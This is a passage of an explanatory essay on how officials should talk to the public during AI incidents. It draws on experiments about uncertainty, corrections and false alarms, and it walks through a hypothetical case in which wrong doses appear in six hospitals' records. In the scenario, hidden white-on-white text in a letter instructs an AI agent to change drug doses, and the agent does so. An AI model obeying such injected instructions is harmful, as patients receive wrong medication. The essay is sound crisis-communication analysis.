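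The American government used such a power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls restrict who may obtain a technology, so using them doesn't require proof that a model has caused harm. One argument for such an order is that it can be reversed, as this one was after 19 days, while harm that occurs as a government waits for proof may be permanent.

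Lawfare's analysis concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Officials can have good reasons for secrecy, since describing a dangerous ability may help someone use it. But without an account of the evidence, outsiders can't tell a justified precaution from an overreaction or a favour to a competitor. Customers who lose a model overnight will have to guess why if officials don't explain.

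## Experiments on official statements, warnings and corrections

Officials who do explain a failure have to decide how sure to sound, which rumors to deny and what to disclose before anyone asks. Researchers have tested these choices by randomly assigning people to see different versions of a statement and comparing the groups' answers. They usually report the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, written as d. The national experiment on miscalculated benefits found a d of 0.35.

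### Admitting uncertainty

Officials often fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. To test whether it does, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or the statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines all four experiments and compares each group with people who read no mention of uncertainty.

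| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number (d) | Change in trust in its source (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range barely affected trust in the source, while the vague sentence reduced it somewhat. Words such as "estimated" and "around" didn't reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice that they expressed uncertainty.

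The researchers then tested a range on 1,531 readers of the live BBC News website and found no loss of trust. These readers already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness and competence, so the test is weak evidence about how a range affects trust in a distrusted speaker. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported much the same result for Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Older research was more mixed. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49 percent of participants across several studies took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

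All these experiments concerned the size of a number, but the minister doesn't know which of several causes is right. "We don't know why payments failed" gives no range, and it resembles the sentence that reduced trust. The minister can still give ranges for things that staff can count, such as how many customers the failure has affected. Giving a percentage for each possible cause might also work, but none of the experiments tested that.

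### When a confident claim fails

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, studied what happens when an official's claim turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60 percent effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then learned that better research put the figure nearer 40 percent.

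Before that news, the two groups trusted the representative equally. Afterwards trust fell in both, but it ended lower among people who had read the confident version (d = 0.34). Caution limited the loss of trust even though the cautious statement was also wrong, since its range did not include 40 percent. The two versions differed in several ways, though, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the reason given for it or the softer promises helped most. Participants already had little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, averaging 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so this experiment is more relevant than the BBC test to a minister the public distrusts.

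Results in other fields are mostly similar. Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which participants learned that a terrorist attack had happened and then read earlier forecasts. The participants found forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less worthy of blame. In a study of geological forecasts, however, expressing uncertainty made no difference after an unlikely event. In an earlier vaccine experiment, participants immediately placed less trust in a speaker who was "not sure exactly how effective it will be".

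Combining these results gives a rough estimate of when a confident statement preserves more trust than a cautious one. If a vague admission of uncertainty lowers trust in the speaker by 0.21 standard deviations, and trust is 0.34 lower after a failed confident claim than after a failed cautious one, confidence preserves more trust on average only when the chance of being wrong is below 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.34), or 38 percent. If the admission lowers trust by only 0.03, as a numerical range did, the limit falls to 8 percent. The studies used different topics and questions, so the exact percentages mean little. But a minister who names the most likely of several causes within the hour could easily be wrong more than 38 percent of the time.

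### Why a bare denial is weak

People often keep relying on a false explanation after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The standard reference is a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Their 1993 paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, describes an experiment in which 81 students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Most read that someone had carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some later read that the closet had been empty, and some of those also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags. The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers counted the answers that relied on the carelessly stored paint and gas.

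| What the students read | Average number of answers relying on paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, with no correction | 4.32 |
| The same, then that the closet had been empty | 4.14 |
| The same, then that the closet had been empty and there were petrol-soaked rags | 2.60 |
| An empty closet from the start, and petrol-soaked rags | 2.10 |

With the last group as the baseline, the denial alone removed about 8 percent of the false explanation's influence, and the denial with a replacement removed about 77 percent. Of the students who received only the denial, 95 percent could recall it, but they had no other explanation for the fire. In a related experiment, students who read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas rarely used this to explain the fire, so a false claim seems to persist because it explains something, not merely because people remember it.

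In that related experiment, 64.5 percent of the 61 students referred to the paint or gas at least once without contradicting it, but only 13 percent named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. A poll after an AI incident could similarly find that few people still blamed hackers, even if many still reasoned as though hackers had done it.

The replacement cause, arson, was more dramatic than careless storage. A broken storage unit might not displace a cyberattack as easily. The students also read only that rags had been found in suspicious circumstances, with no confirmation of arson. An unconfirmed cause can therefore displace a false one, and presumably a second false cause could too.

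The effect looks smaller in newer work. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated a version of the warehouse experiment with 44 French speakers. People who had read the false claim and its correction still relied on the claim more than people who had never read it, with an effect size (d) of 0.69, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 original. With so few participants, the true figure could be from 0.08 to 1.29.

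Laurent and colleagues also discuss two experiments from 2019 that found no difference between such groups. But in those experiments, even the group that never read the false claim read a denial that mentioned the paint and gas, so either the correction worked completely or the denial gave people an idea they hadn't had before. If denials can do that, a minister who says "this was not a cyberattack" could make some viewers suspect one, though during a national failure most would probably have thought of it already.

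*The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015) found that corrections worked less well when a news story had implied the wrong cause rather than stating it, even if the correction gave another cause. The true report that an AI agent changed the payment code at eight o'clock also implies a wrong cause without stating it, so that mistake may be harder to correct.

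### What corrections achieve on average

Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*. On average, a little of a false claim's influence remained after a correction (a correlation of −0.05, or a d of about 0.1). Far more remained in the warehouse experiment, so a bare denial may not usually fail as badly as it did there.

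A widely cited 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this result came from combining two different measures, one of how much a correction lowers belief in a false claim and one of how much of the claim's influence remains. Suppose people who never hear a false claim rate its truth at 40 out of 100, people who hear it rate it at 60, and people who also hear a correction rate it at 50. The correction has lowered belief by 10 points, and 10 points of the claim's influence remain. Counting the first as +10 and the second as −10 gives an average of zero, although the correction undid half of the claim's effect.

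In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the method, partly on the grounds that most experiments had measured only one of the two effects. But they put the effect of corrections alone at d = 0.39 and wrote that they had never suggested corrections had no effect. They also found signs that researchers had left failed corrections unpublished, so 0.39 may be too high. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected to such averages altogether because they mix good studies with bad ones. The safest conclusion is that corrections usually reduce false beliefs but seldom eliminate them.

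Alternative explanations also seem to modestly reduce belief in conspiracy theories, as do fact-checks, according to a new meta-analysis described in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026).

### Who should make the correction

*Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) varied who made the correction. In one news story, fish die in a river and people blame pollution from a mine. Someone, such as a biologist at the water department or an employee of the mine, then denies that the mine was responsible. Across the stories, corrections from untrustworthy people had no effect, and the speaker's expertise made no difference.

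An AI developer's engineers have expertise but also an obvious interest in the answer. If they are the only people who deny that their model broke the payment system, the denial may achieve nothing, even if it is true. The minister would do better to have the denial come from someone with access to the logs and no stake in the result. But Ecker and Antonio also found that even highly credible corrections left some of the original claim's influence in place, so the minister would still need to offer another explanation for the failure.

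In Walter and Tukachinsky's analysis, corrections also worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. This fits the result on trust, because people who admit their own mistakes have little to gain from lying about them. A minister who has wrongly blamed a foreign state should therefore retract the accusation personally.

Officials can also prepare people for a correction. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on a withdrawn claim if researchers had told them beforehand, in detail, how withdrawn claims keep influencing people. A general reminder that journalists don't always check their facts helped less. The warning officials give in most emergencies, that "early reports are often wrong", is closer to the general reminder.

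### Denying an attack without knowing the cause

The results give officials reasons both to name a cause early and to wait. If they say only "this was not a cyberattack", without giving another cause, many people will go on using the explanation they already have. If officials wait until they can name the real cause, the false explanation has time to spread, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well after a delay or after people have heard the false claim several times. But if officials guess at the cause, they may have to correct the guess later, and they will lose more trust if they sounded certain.

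Officials could partly solve this problem by explaining the immediate fault first, since engineers often find it within hours. The minister could say that a rule began rejecting every card and that nobody yet knows why it changed. Viewers would have a true account of part of the failure and a reason to expect further explanation. This might not satisfy anyone who wants to know who changed the rule, and none of the experiments described here tested a partial explanation.

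When nobody has found even the immediate fault, a denial that offers no other explanation can still be worthwhile if the rumor is dangerous enough. It could matter a great deal if slightly fewer people believed that a neighboring country had attacked them, but probably not if slightly fewer blamed old software. Officials should deny only what they have checked, though. Otherwise they may confidently rule out an attack and later find that there was one.

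### Disclosing bad news first

Lawyers "steal thunder" when they reveal damaging facts about their own client before the other side can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested this on mock jurors in 1993 and found that damaging evidence did less harm when the side it hurt disclosed it first. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported in 2005 that people found an organisation more credible when it announced its own crisis than when someone else did. They also reported that people who found the organisation more credible thought the crisis was less severe.

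In a 2003 experiment by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams, the advantage of early disclosure disappeared once the opposing lawyer told jurors that the disclosure was a tactic. Rivals and critics would probably say the same about a developer's announcement after an AI incident. Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper found in the same year that early disclosure made an organisation's spokespeople more credible to journalists, but also made the journalists more interested in the story.

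In these comparisons the bad news comes out either way, so disclosure looks more attractive than it would to a company that hopes to keep a secret. If a company loses 2 units of reputation by announcing a fault and 5 if someone else exposes it, silence does less damage on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40 percent. OpenAI might have remained silent about the Hugging Face intrusion on that reasoning. The experiments therefore give companies a good reason to disclose what others are likely to find, but laws are still needed to make them disclose the rest.

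Early disclosure can also conflict with the research on hints. If the payment company announces at 10:45 that its agent changed the code that morning, nobody can later accuse it of hiding the change. But many listeners will assume that the change caused the failure, and that belief will be hard to correct. Also saying how often the agent makes such changes might help.

### Warning too often

Officials who warn the public before they are sure will sometimes be wrong, and they may worry that people will ignore the next warning. The best field data come from American tornado warnings, because roughly three in four have been false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. In 2015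 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such pattern in 2019, when they surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take it. In both surveys, people had little idea of their county's record. People are unlikely to be put off by a record they don't know, so counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. The evidence for a "cry wolf" effect is mixed, and any effect is probably modest.

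Including a probability in a warning may help people more than reducing false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads after reading forecasts of freezing weather. A somewhat lower rate of false alarms made little difference to the quality of their decisions, but adding the probability of freezing improved it. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly found that people tolerate uncertainty well when it is given as a number.

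Warnings about AI incidents would be much rarer than tornado warnings. A family in Oklahoma may hear dozens of tornado warnings over the years, so one more false alarm hardly changes the share that were false. If a government had issued only two warnings about AI systems and one was false, people would remember it, as they remember Hawaii's missile alert. Following the advice could also be more disruptive. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour, but a bank that disconnects its AI agents might lose a day's work.

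### Apologising

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between pairs of apologies. The chatbot only said sorry in the rote apology, explained why the mistake had happened in the explanatory one, and acknowledged its effect on the user in the empathic one. All three types came with the same correct answer.

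People chose the explanatory apology most often overall, and clearly preferred it when the chatbot had given the wrong time for a booking. They preferred the empathic apology when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who turned out to want engineering. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a research paper. About 12 percent of those who rejected an explanatory apology said that it made excuses or shifted the blame.

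These results are weak evidence about companies. Participants said which apology they liked, but the researchers didn't measure whether any apology restored trust. The harm was trivial, and every conversation ended with a satisfied user. The chatbot also apologised for itself, but when asked how far chatbots are responsible for what they do, about 31 percent of participants pointed to the people who make or use them. Those participants might think an apology from the payment company's agent came from the wrong party.

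On the first morning, an apology that explains the cause has the same problem as any other statement about the cause. The company can still apologise at once for what customers have been through, since it knows that their cards didn't work. Blaming a contractor or "user error" in the same statement would invite the complaint about excuses, and the company might later have to withdraw the claim.

### Real rumors and distrusted speakers

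Corrections work much better on falsehoods that researchers invent than on real ones. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.48 for invented falsehoods (a d of about 1.1) and 0.14 for real ones (about 0.3). For political falsehoods it was 0.15. People have usually believed the real ones for longer and have more reason to defend them. An AI incident would fall somewhere in between, because the claims about it would be new but people would already have opinions of the government and AI companies. By the second week, when the claims had become part of a political argument, the lower figures would probably be the better guide.

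In nearly all of these experiments, people also see one correction and answer questions soon afterwards, with nobody disputing the correction. Officials in the Iberian blackout faced fake news stories and accusations of a cover-up. An official's careful range could reach people as a headline that omits it, or beside a fabricated clip of the official saying something else. Ecker and Antonio studied distrusted speakers, and Ashktorab and colleagues studied an AI system's mistakes, but neither study combined a distrusted government, active opponents and an AI system that might be at fault.

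The advantage of corrections that supply a replacement cause is the finding most likely to apply to an AI incident, because a person trying to understand a payment failure needs a cause as much as a student reading about a fire does. How much trust officials would lose by admitting uncertainty is much less certain. Trusted statisticians discussing unemployment lost almost none, but a minister whom half the country already suspects of a cover-up could lose far more by saying the same thing.

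## What to say in the first three days

Officials explaining an AI incident can draw on at least four bodies of guidance. These conflict over how much to say about the cause, mainly because they were written for different emergencies and audiences.

### Guidance written for other emergencies

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) Manual* for anyone who speaks for an organisation responding to an emergency. Its introduction, CDC's *CERC* (2018), sets out six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first matters because people often come to prefer the first source they hear, but it can conflict with being right when the cause is unknown. In that case, CDC's *CERC in an Infectious Disease Outbreak* advises officials to share whatever facts they have and promise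 nothing uncertain. The manual covers cyber incidents, but CDC last updated its chapters between 2014 and 2019, before hospitals had AI agents.

Researcher Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to help organisations protect their reputations once they have told people how to stay safe. It sorts crises into three groups by how responsible the public will hold the organisation. The organisation is a victim if someone tampers with its product, and a technical fault counts as an accident. Human error falls in the most damaging group, along with deliberate misconduct. Excuses may be enough after an accident, but human error or misconduct calls for an apology or compensation.

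To use the theory, an organisation has to know what kind of crisis it faces. If a hospital's AI agent alters patients' records, an outsider may have tampered with the agent, the software may have failed, or staff may have given it too much access. The theory puts each of these causes in a different group, and the hospital would be tempted to choose the one least damaging to itself.

The NTSB, the federal agency that investigated the Uber crash, releases facts long before it announces a cause. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, it tries to brief reporters every day at the scene of a major accident but never announces a cause there. It publishes a preliminary report, containing only facts, after about a month, and the probable cause after one to two years. For example, the board was due to vote on 27 January 2026 on the cause of the 29 January 2025 collision between an airliner and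 an Army helicopter near Washington (The Air Current, 2026).

Companies that help the NTSB investigate an accident have to follow similar rules. Under the agency's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), an airline may say when it last inspected an aircraft, but not that the aircraft had no relevant maintenance problems. A manufacturer may not insist that its equipment played no harmful part. As a rule of thumb, a company can say after an accident whatever it could have said the day before. An AI developer under these rules couldn't announce on the first morning that its model had worked as intended.

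American intelligence agencies give judgments before they have proof. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. It also requires them to assess alternative explanations, say when a judgment has changed, and use standard terms for likelihood.

| Almost no chance | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Roughly even chance | Likely | Very likely | Almost certain |
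|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | 5–20% | 20–45% | 45–55% | 55–80% | 80–95% | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, but not in the same sentence as its likelihood. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, found that the directive had never defined confidence levels, that agencies used them differently, and that they confused even senior readers. Officials speaking to the public should leave out confidence levels and say what evidence is missing.

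The likelihood terms suit past events, such as who carried out an attack, though Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* mentions a debate over this. A probability can describe what the speaker knows. For example, if a coin has already landed under someone's hand, anyone who hasn't seen it should still say the chance of heads is 50 percent. But Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that states gave a likelihood or confidence level in only a few of their public accusations.

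The conflict is clearest when a rumor spreads on the first morning that hackers altered the hospital's records.

| Guidance | Main users | Probable advice about the rumor |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | Officials in an emergency | Answer it quickly with the facts available |
| Coombs | Organisations with a reputation to protect | Look after patients, then respond according to how responsible the hospital seems |
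| NTSB | Investigators and the companies that help them | Give facts and discuss no causes |
| Intelligence directive | Analysts who advise policymakers | Say how likely it is and what else could explain the evidence |

The CDC's advice suits the first hours of an AI incident best, because patients need to know how to stay safe whatever the cause. The NTSB's rules suit the companies involved, but officials can't stay silent about causes for a year, because other hospitals need to know whether to disconnect the agent, change passwords or check their databases. The intelligence terms become useful once there is enough evidence to support them. Coombs's advice about apologies and compensation can mostly wait until the cause is clearer.

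### Hour 1: wrong doses at six hospitals

Suppose that at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday, nurses in a regional network of six hospitals notice that some doses in the electronic records don't match the pharmacy's printouts. An AI agent updates these records from incoming letters. Staff disconnect the agent and switch to the printouts.

*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) makes such an incident sound plausible. It cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 28 percent of organisations already had AI agents in live use. The survey was done for Imprivata, a security company that gains if hospitals worry about their agents. Bettelheim also reports warnings that agents with broad access could change doctors' orders, and that an outsider could take control of an agent by feeding it instructions.

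The region's health director speaks for all six hospitals at 8 a.m.

| Statement | Reason | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| "Some medication records at our six hospitals are wrong, and I'm sorry for the worry this is causing." | Staff have confirmed the fact, and the apology doesn't guess at a cause. | "We are experiencing a minor technical issue." |
| "We don't yet know why, how many patients it affects or whether anyone has been harmed." | People learn which questions are still open. | "Patient safety was never at risk." |
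| "We are checking other software, a possible intruder and an AI agent that edits 4,000 records a day, which we have disconnected as a precaution." | The director mentions the agent before anyone else can, and the daily figure shows why its presence proves little. | "We have shut down the rogue AI responsible." |
| "If you collected a new prescription since Monday evening, call our helpline before your next dose; otherwise, take your medicines as usual." | Those at risk have something specific to do, and everyone else knows they can carry on. | "Please remain calm." |
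| "I'll speak again at 1 p.m., or sooner if this advice changes." | A fixed time tells people when to expect news. | "Further information will follow in due course." |

Most listeners would take "technical issue" to rule out an intruder, even though the phrase sounds cautious. The figure of 4,000 records passes the NTSB's rule of thumb because the hospitals could have published it on Monday. The helpline needs enough staff before the director mentions it. The CDC's outbreak guide similarly warns against sending people to doctors who are turning patients away.

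The hospitals' lawyers may want the director to say much less. Bettelheim notes that providers could face major lawsuits if an agent contributes to a bad outcome. The lawyers have good reason to oppose any early claim about cause or fault, which could be wrong and hard to take back in court, but this statement contains none. Leaving out the warning about new prescriptions could injure someone and would probably weaken the hospitals' legal position. The CDC advises organisations to decide before a crisis who approves statements, so the lawyers can agree most of the wording in advance.

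The NTSB keeps lawyers out of its evening progress meetings, and its form for participating companies bars NTSB representatives from holding a legal position or representing claimants or insurers. American law also keeps the board's findings of probable cause out of lawsuits. A hospital network investigating its own agent can't count on the same protection, so its lawyers have more reason to worry about what it writes down.

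### Hour 6: the agent's login

By noon, staff have found that the wrong entries came through the agent's login. To interpret this, the director's advisers first need to estimate how likely each cause was before anyone saw the log, but they have no good base rates. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, reported that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, had expanded its reporting network to fill a gap in the data on clinical AI errors.

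The advisers therefore guess that the chance of a fault in other software is 60 percent, of a mistake by the agent 30 percent, and of an intruder 10 percent. They also guess how likely this log would be under each cause, as shown in the third column. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each cause's two figures together and divide each product by the sum of the three products.

| Cause | Before the log | Chance of this log if true | Product | After the log |
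|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in other software | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 15% |
| Mistake by the agent | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 69% |
| Intruder | 10% | 60% | 0.06 | 15% |

In the intelligence agencies' terms, a mistake by the agent is now "likely" and an intruder is "very unlikely". The chance of an intruder is 15 percent, close to the chance of rolling a six with one die, but most people would hear "very unlikely" as a denial. If the director uses these terms, the numbers should go with them.

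The result also depends heavily on the first guesses. Advisers who had started with 80 percent for other software, 10 percent for a mistake by the agent and 10 percent for an intruder would now give the agent's mistake 39 percent, which is "unlikely". If they had started with 30, 60 and 10 percent, they would give it 86 percent, which is "very likely". Publishing a likelihood is sensible only if reasonable starting guesses lead to the same term. At 1 p.m. they don't, so the director reports the log without ranking the causes.

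| Statement | Reason | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| "We have found 212 wrong entries so far; three patients received wrong doses, and doctors are treating them." | Staff can count these, and "so far" warns that the total may rise. | "Only a handful of patients are affected." |
| "The changes came through the AI agent's login, but we don't yet know whether the agent made a mistake." | The director reports the finding and immediately says what it doesn't prove. | "The log confirms that AI altered the records." |
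| "An intruder or another program could have used that login, so we are still checking all three explanations." | Listeners hear the alternatives before they settle on one. | "We have ruled out a cyberattack." |
| "This morning's advice about new prescriptions still applies, and anyone with an appointment should come as planned." | Repeating the advice shows that it hasn't changed. | "There is nothing the public needs to do." |
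| "I'll speak again at 7 tomorrow morning, whether or not we know more." | The director promises a time but not an answer. | "We will have the answer by tomorrow." |

### Hour 24: a hidden instruction

Overnight, engineers read the letters that the agent had processed. One contains instructions to the agent, hidden in white text on a white background, to change doses of the drugs whose records are wrong. The advisers think there was a 50 percent chance of finding such a letter if an intruder was responsible, since the intruder might have used a stolen password instead. They put the chance at 1 percent if an intruder was not responsible, to allow for a leftover security test or a forgery. They apply Bayes' rule again, starting from the previous result.

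| Cause | After the log | Chance of this letter if true | Product | After the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in other software | 15.4% | 1% | 0.0015 | 2% |
| Mistake by the agent | 69.2% | 1% | 0.0069 | 8% |
| Intruder | 15.4% | 50% | 0.0769 | 90% |

An intruder is now "very likely". The other two sets of starting guesses give 84 percent and just under 95 percent, which also count as "very likely", so the director can publish that label. A director who had blamed the agent's own mistake on Tuesday afternoon would now have to retract that.

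The 1 percent figure needs more checking than the starting guesses. If the chance of a leftover test or a forgery were 10 percent, the estimate for an intruder would fall to 48 percent. Before the director speaks, someone should ask whether the hospitals or the developer had been testing the agent, and check the letter's arrival time against records an intruder couldn't have edited.

Other hospitals use the same agent, and its developer needs two days to fix the weakness. The developer and the police ask the director to say nothing until it is fixed. Their request is reasonable, because anyone who learned how the letter worked could copy it. But if the director says nothing, the public will have only Tuesday's news about the agent's login, and most people will conclude that the agent made a mistake. Other hospitals might also leave the agent running.

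The director can announce the intrusion, withhold the method, and say when the method will become public. Other hospitals can get the details privately. The announcement will warn the intruder, though disconnecting the agent has probably done that already. A longer silence could be justified if the intruder still had access somewhere and the police needed time to cut it off. The developer shouldn't decide on a longer silence alone, because it also has commercial reasons for wanting one.

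| Statement | Reason | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| "We have checked every record changed since Monday and found 340 wrong entries." | A complete count replaces Tuesday's partial one. | "The situation is fully under control." |
| "It is very likely, about a 9 in 10 chance, that an outsider tricked the AI agent into making these changes." | The likelihood comes first, so it's harder to cut from a clip, and the sentence mentions both the outsider and the AI. | "It was hackers, not AI." |
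| "This is a new judgment based on evidence we found overnight; we don't know who did it, and we are still checking for a mistake by the agent or a fault in other software." | The director explains the change and names no country without evidence. | "As we suspected from the start, a foreign state did this." |
| "We have phoned everyone whose prescription was wrong, and any hospital that uses this agent should disconnect it now." | Patients know whether they are affected, and other hospitals know what to do. | "Avoid all AI health services until further notice." |
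| "I won't explain the trick until the developer has fixed the weakness, and I'll speak again at 7 on Friday morning." | The director admits to withholding something and gives the reason. | "For security reasons, we cannot comment." |

Saying "It was hackers, not AI" would understate the AI's role, because the agent followed an order it found in a letter. A more careful agent, or one without permission to change doses, would have done no harm.

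The director can give probabilities, although some officials will object that they confuse the public. In the experiments on official statistics, a numerical range reduced trust less than a vague admission of doubt did, though nobody has tested percentages for competing causes. Words alone are confusing too. When American intelligence officers surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officials, they found reasonable agreement on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible". The objection is fairer when a number looks more exact than it is. The advisers' arithmetic gives 90.1 percent, but it starts from guesses, so the director should be no more precise than "about 9 in 10".

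### Hour 72: explaining what was withheld

By Friday the developer has fixed the weakness, so the director can describe the letter.

| Statement | Reason | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| "We have corrected all the records, and the three patients have gone home." | This answers the questions people cared about most on Tuesday. | "We now consider the matter closed." |
| "Hidden text in a letter very likely told the agent to change the doses; the developer has fixed this weakness, so I can now describe it." | The director keeps Wednesday's promise and still doesn't claim certainty. | "We can finally prove exactly what happened." |
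| "Our estimate is the same as on Wednesday; we don't know who wrote the letter, and we are still checking the other explanations and why the agent could change doses without approval." | Listeners learn that the judgment hasn't changed, and that the hospitals are also examining their own part. | "The attackers alone are to blame." |
| "Hospitals should install the fix before reconnecting the agent, and patients can ask us for a list of changes to their records." | Patients can check their own records. | "The agent is now completely safe." |
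| "An outside team will publish the facts it has found within a month, even if it hasn't established the root cause." | This follows the NTSB's practice of a factual report before a finding on cause. | "Lessons will be learned." |

The hospitals are partly victims, but they also gave the agent permission to change doses, which the public may see as human error. If so, Coombs's theory supports a fuller apology and compensation for the three patients. Coombs also warns that an unnecessarily generous response can make people think a crisis is worse than it is, but that is a poor reason to deny compensation to a patient who received the wrong dose.

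### Scoring the spokesperson

Once investigators have established the cause, anyone can grade the director's "9 in 10" with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
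| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Mullin's "98% certainty" in November that there was no cyberattack would score 0.0004 if right and 0.9604 if wrong. Saying 98 percent instead of 80 improves the score by about 0.04 if the claim is right and worsens it by about 0.32 if it is wrong, so 98 percent gives a better average score than 80 only if the true chance is above 89 percent. Officials get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, without exaggerating or hedging more than they need to.

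Officials can also avoid being scored by using common phrases like "no indication," as in CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* (2026). The phrase may mean that a thorough search found nothing or that nobody has looked yet. It also gives no probability to score, whereas people can at least hold Mullin to his figure.

You can't tell from one statement whether an official is well calibrated. Suppose two officials each say they are 98 percent sure, but one is right 98 percent of the time and the other only 80 percent. On any given day both will probably be right, and they will then get the same Brier score, 0.0004. One success is only about 1.2 times as likely from the first official as from the second (0.98 / 0.80). One failure is stronger evidence, since it is ten times as likely from the overconfident official (0.20 / 0.02), but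 even the well-calibrated official should be wrong about once in 50 statements.

A longer record separates the two officials better. The overconfident official would have only about a 1 percent chance of being right 20 times in a row, compared with 67 percent for the other official. Few officials will ever comment on 20 serious AI incidents, so a government would have to include their statements about ordinary outages, floods and product recalls. An official may be better at judging floods than at judging AI agents, so the combined record would be only a rough guide.

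Someone would need to write down each claim and its probability when the official makes it, and get agreement on who will decide whether it was right. That shouldn't be the developer or the official's own department. Some claims will never get a score because investigators can't establish the cause. Those should stay on the list, since the easiest cases to settle may also be the easiest to judge correctly on the first day.
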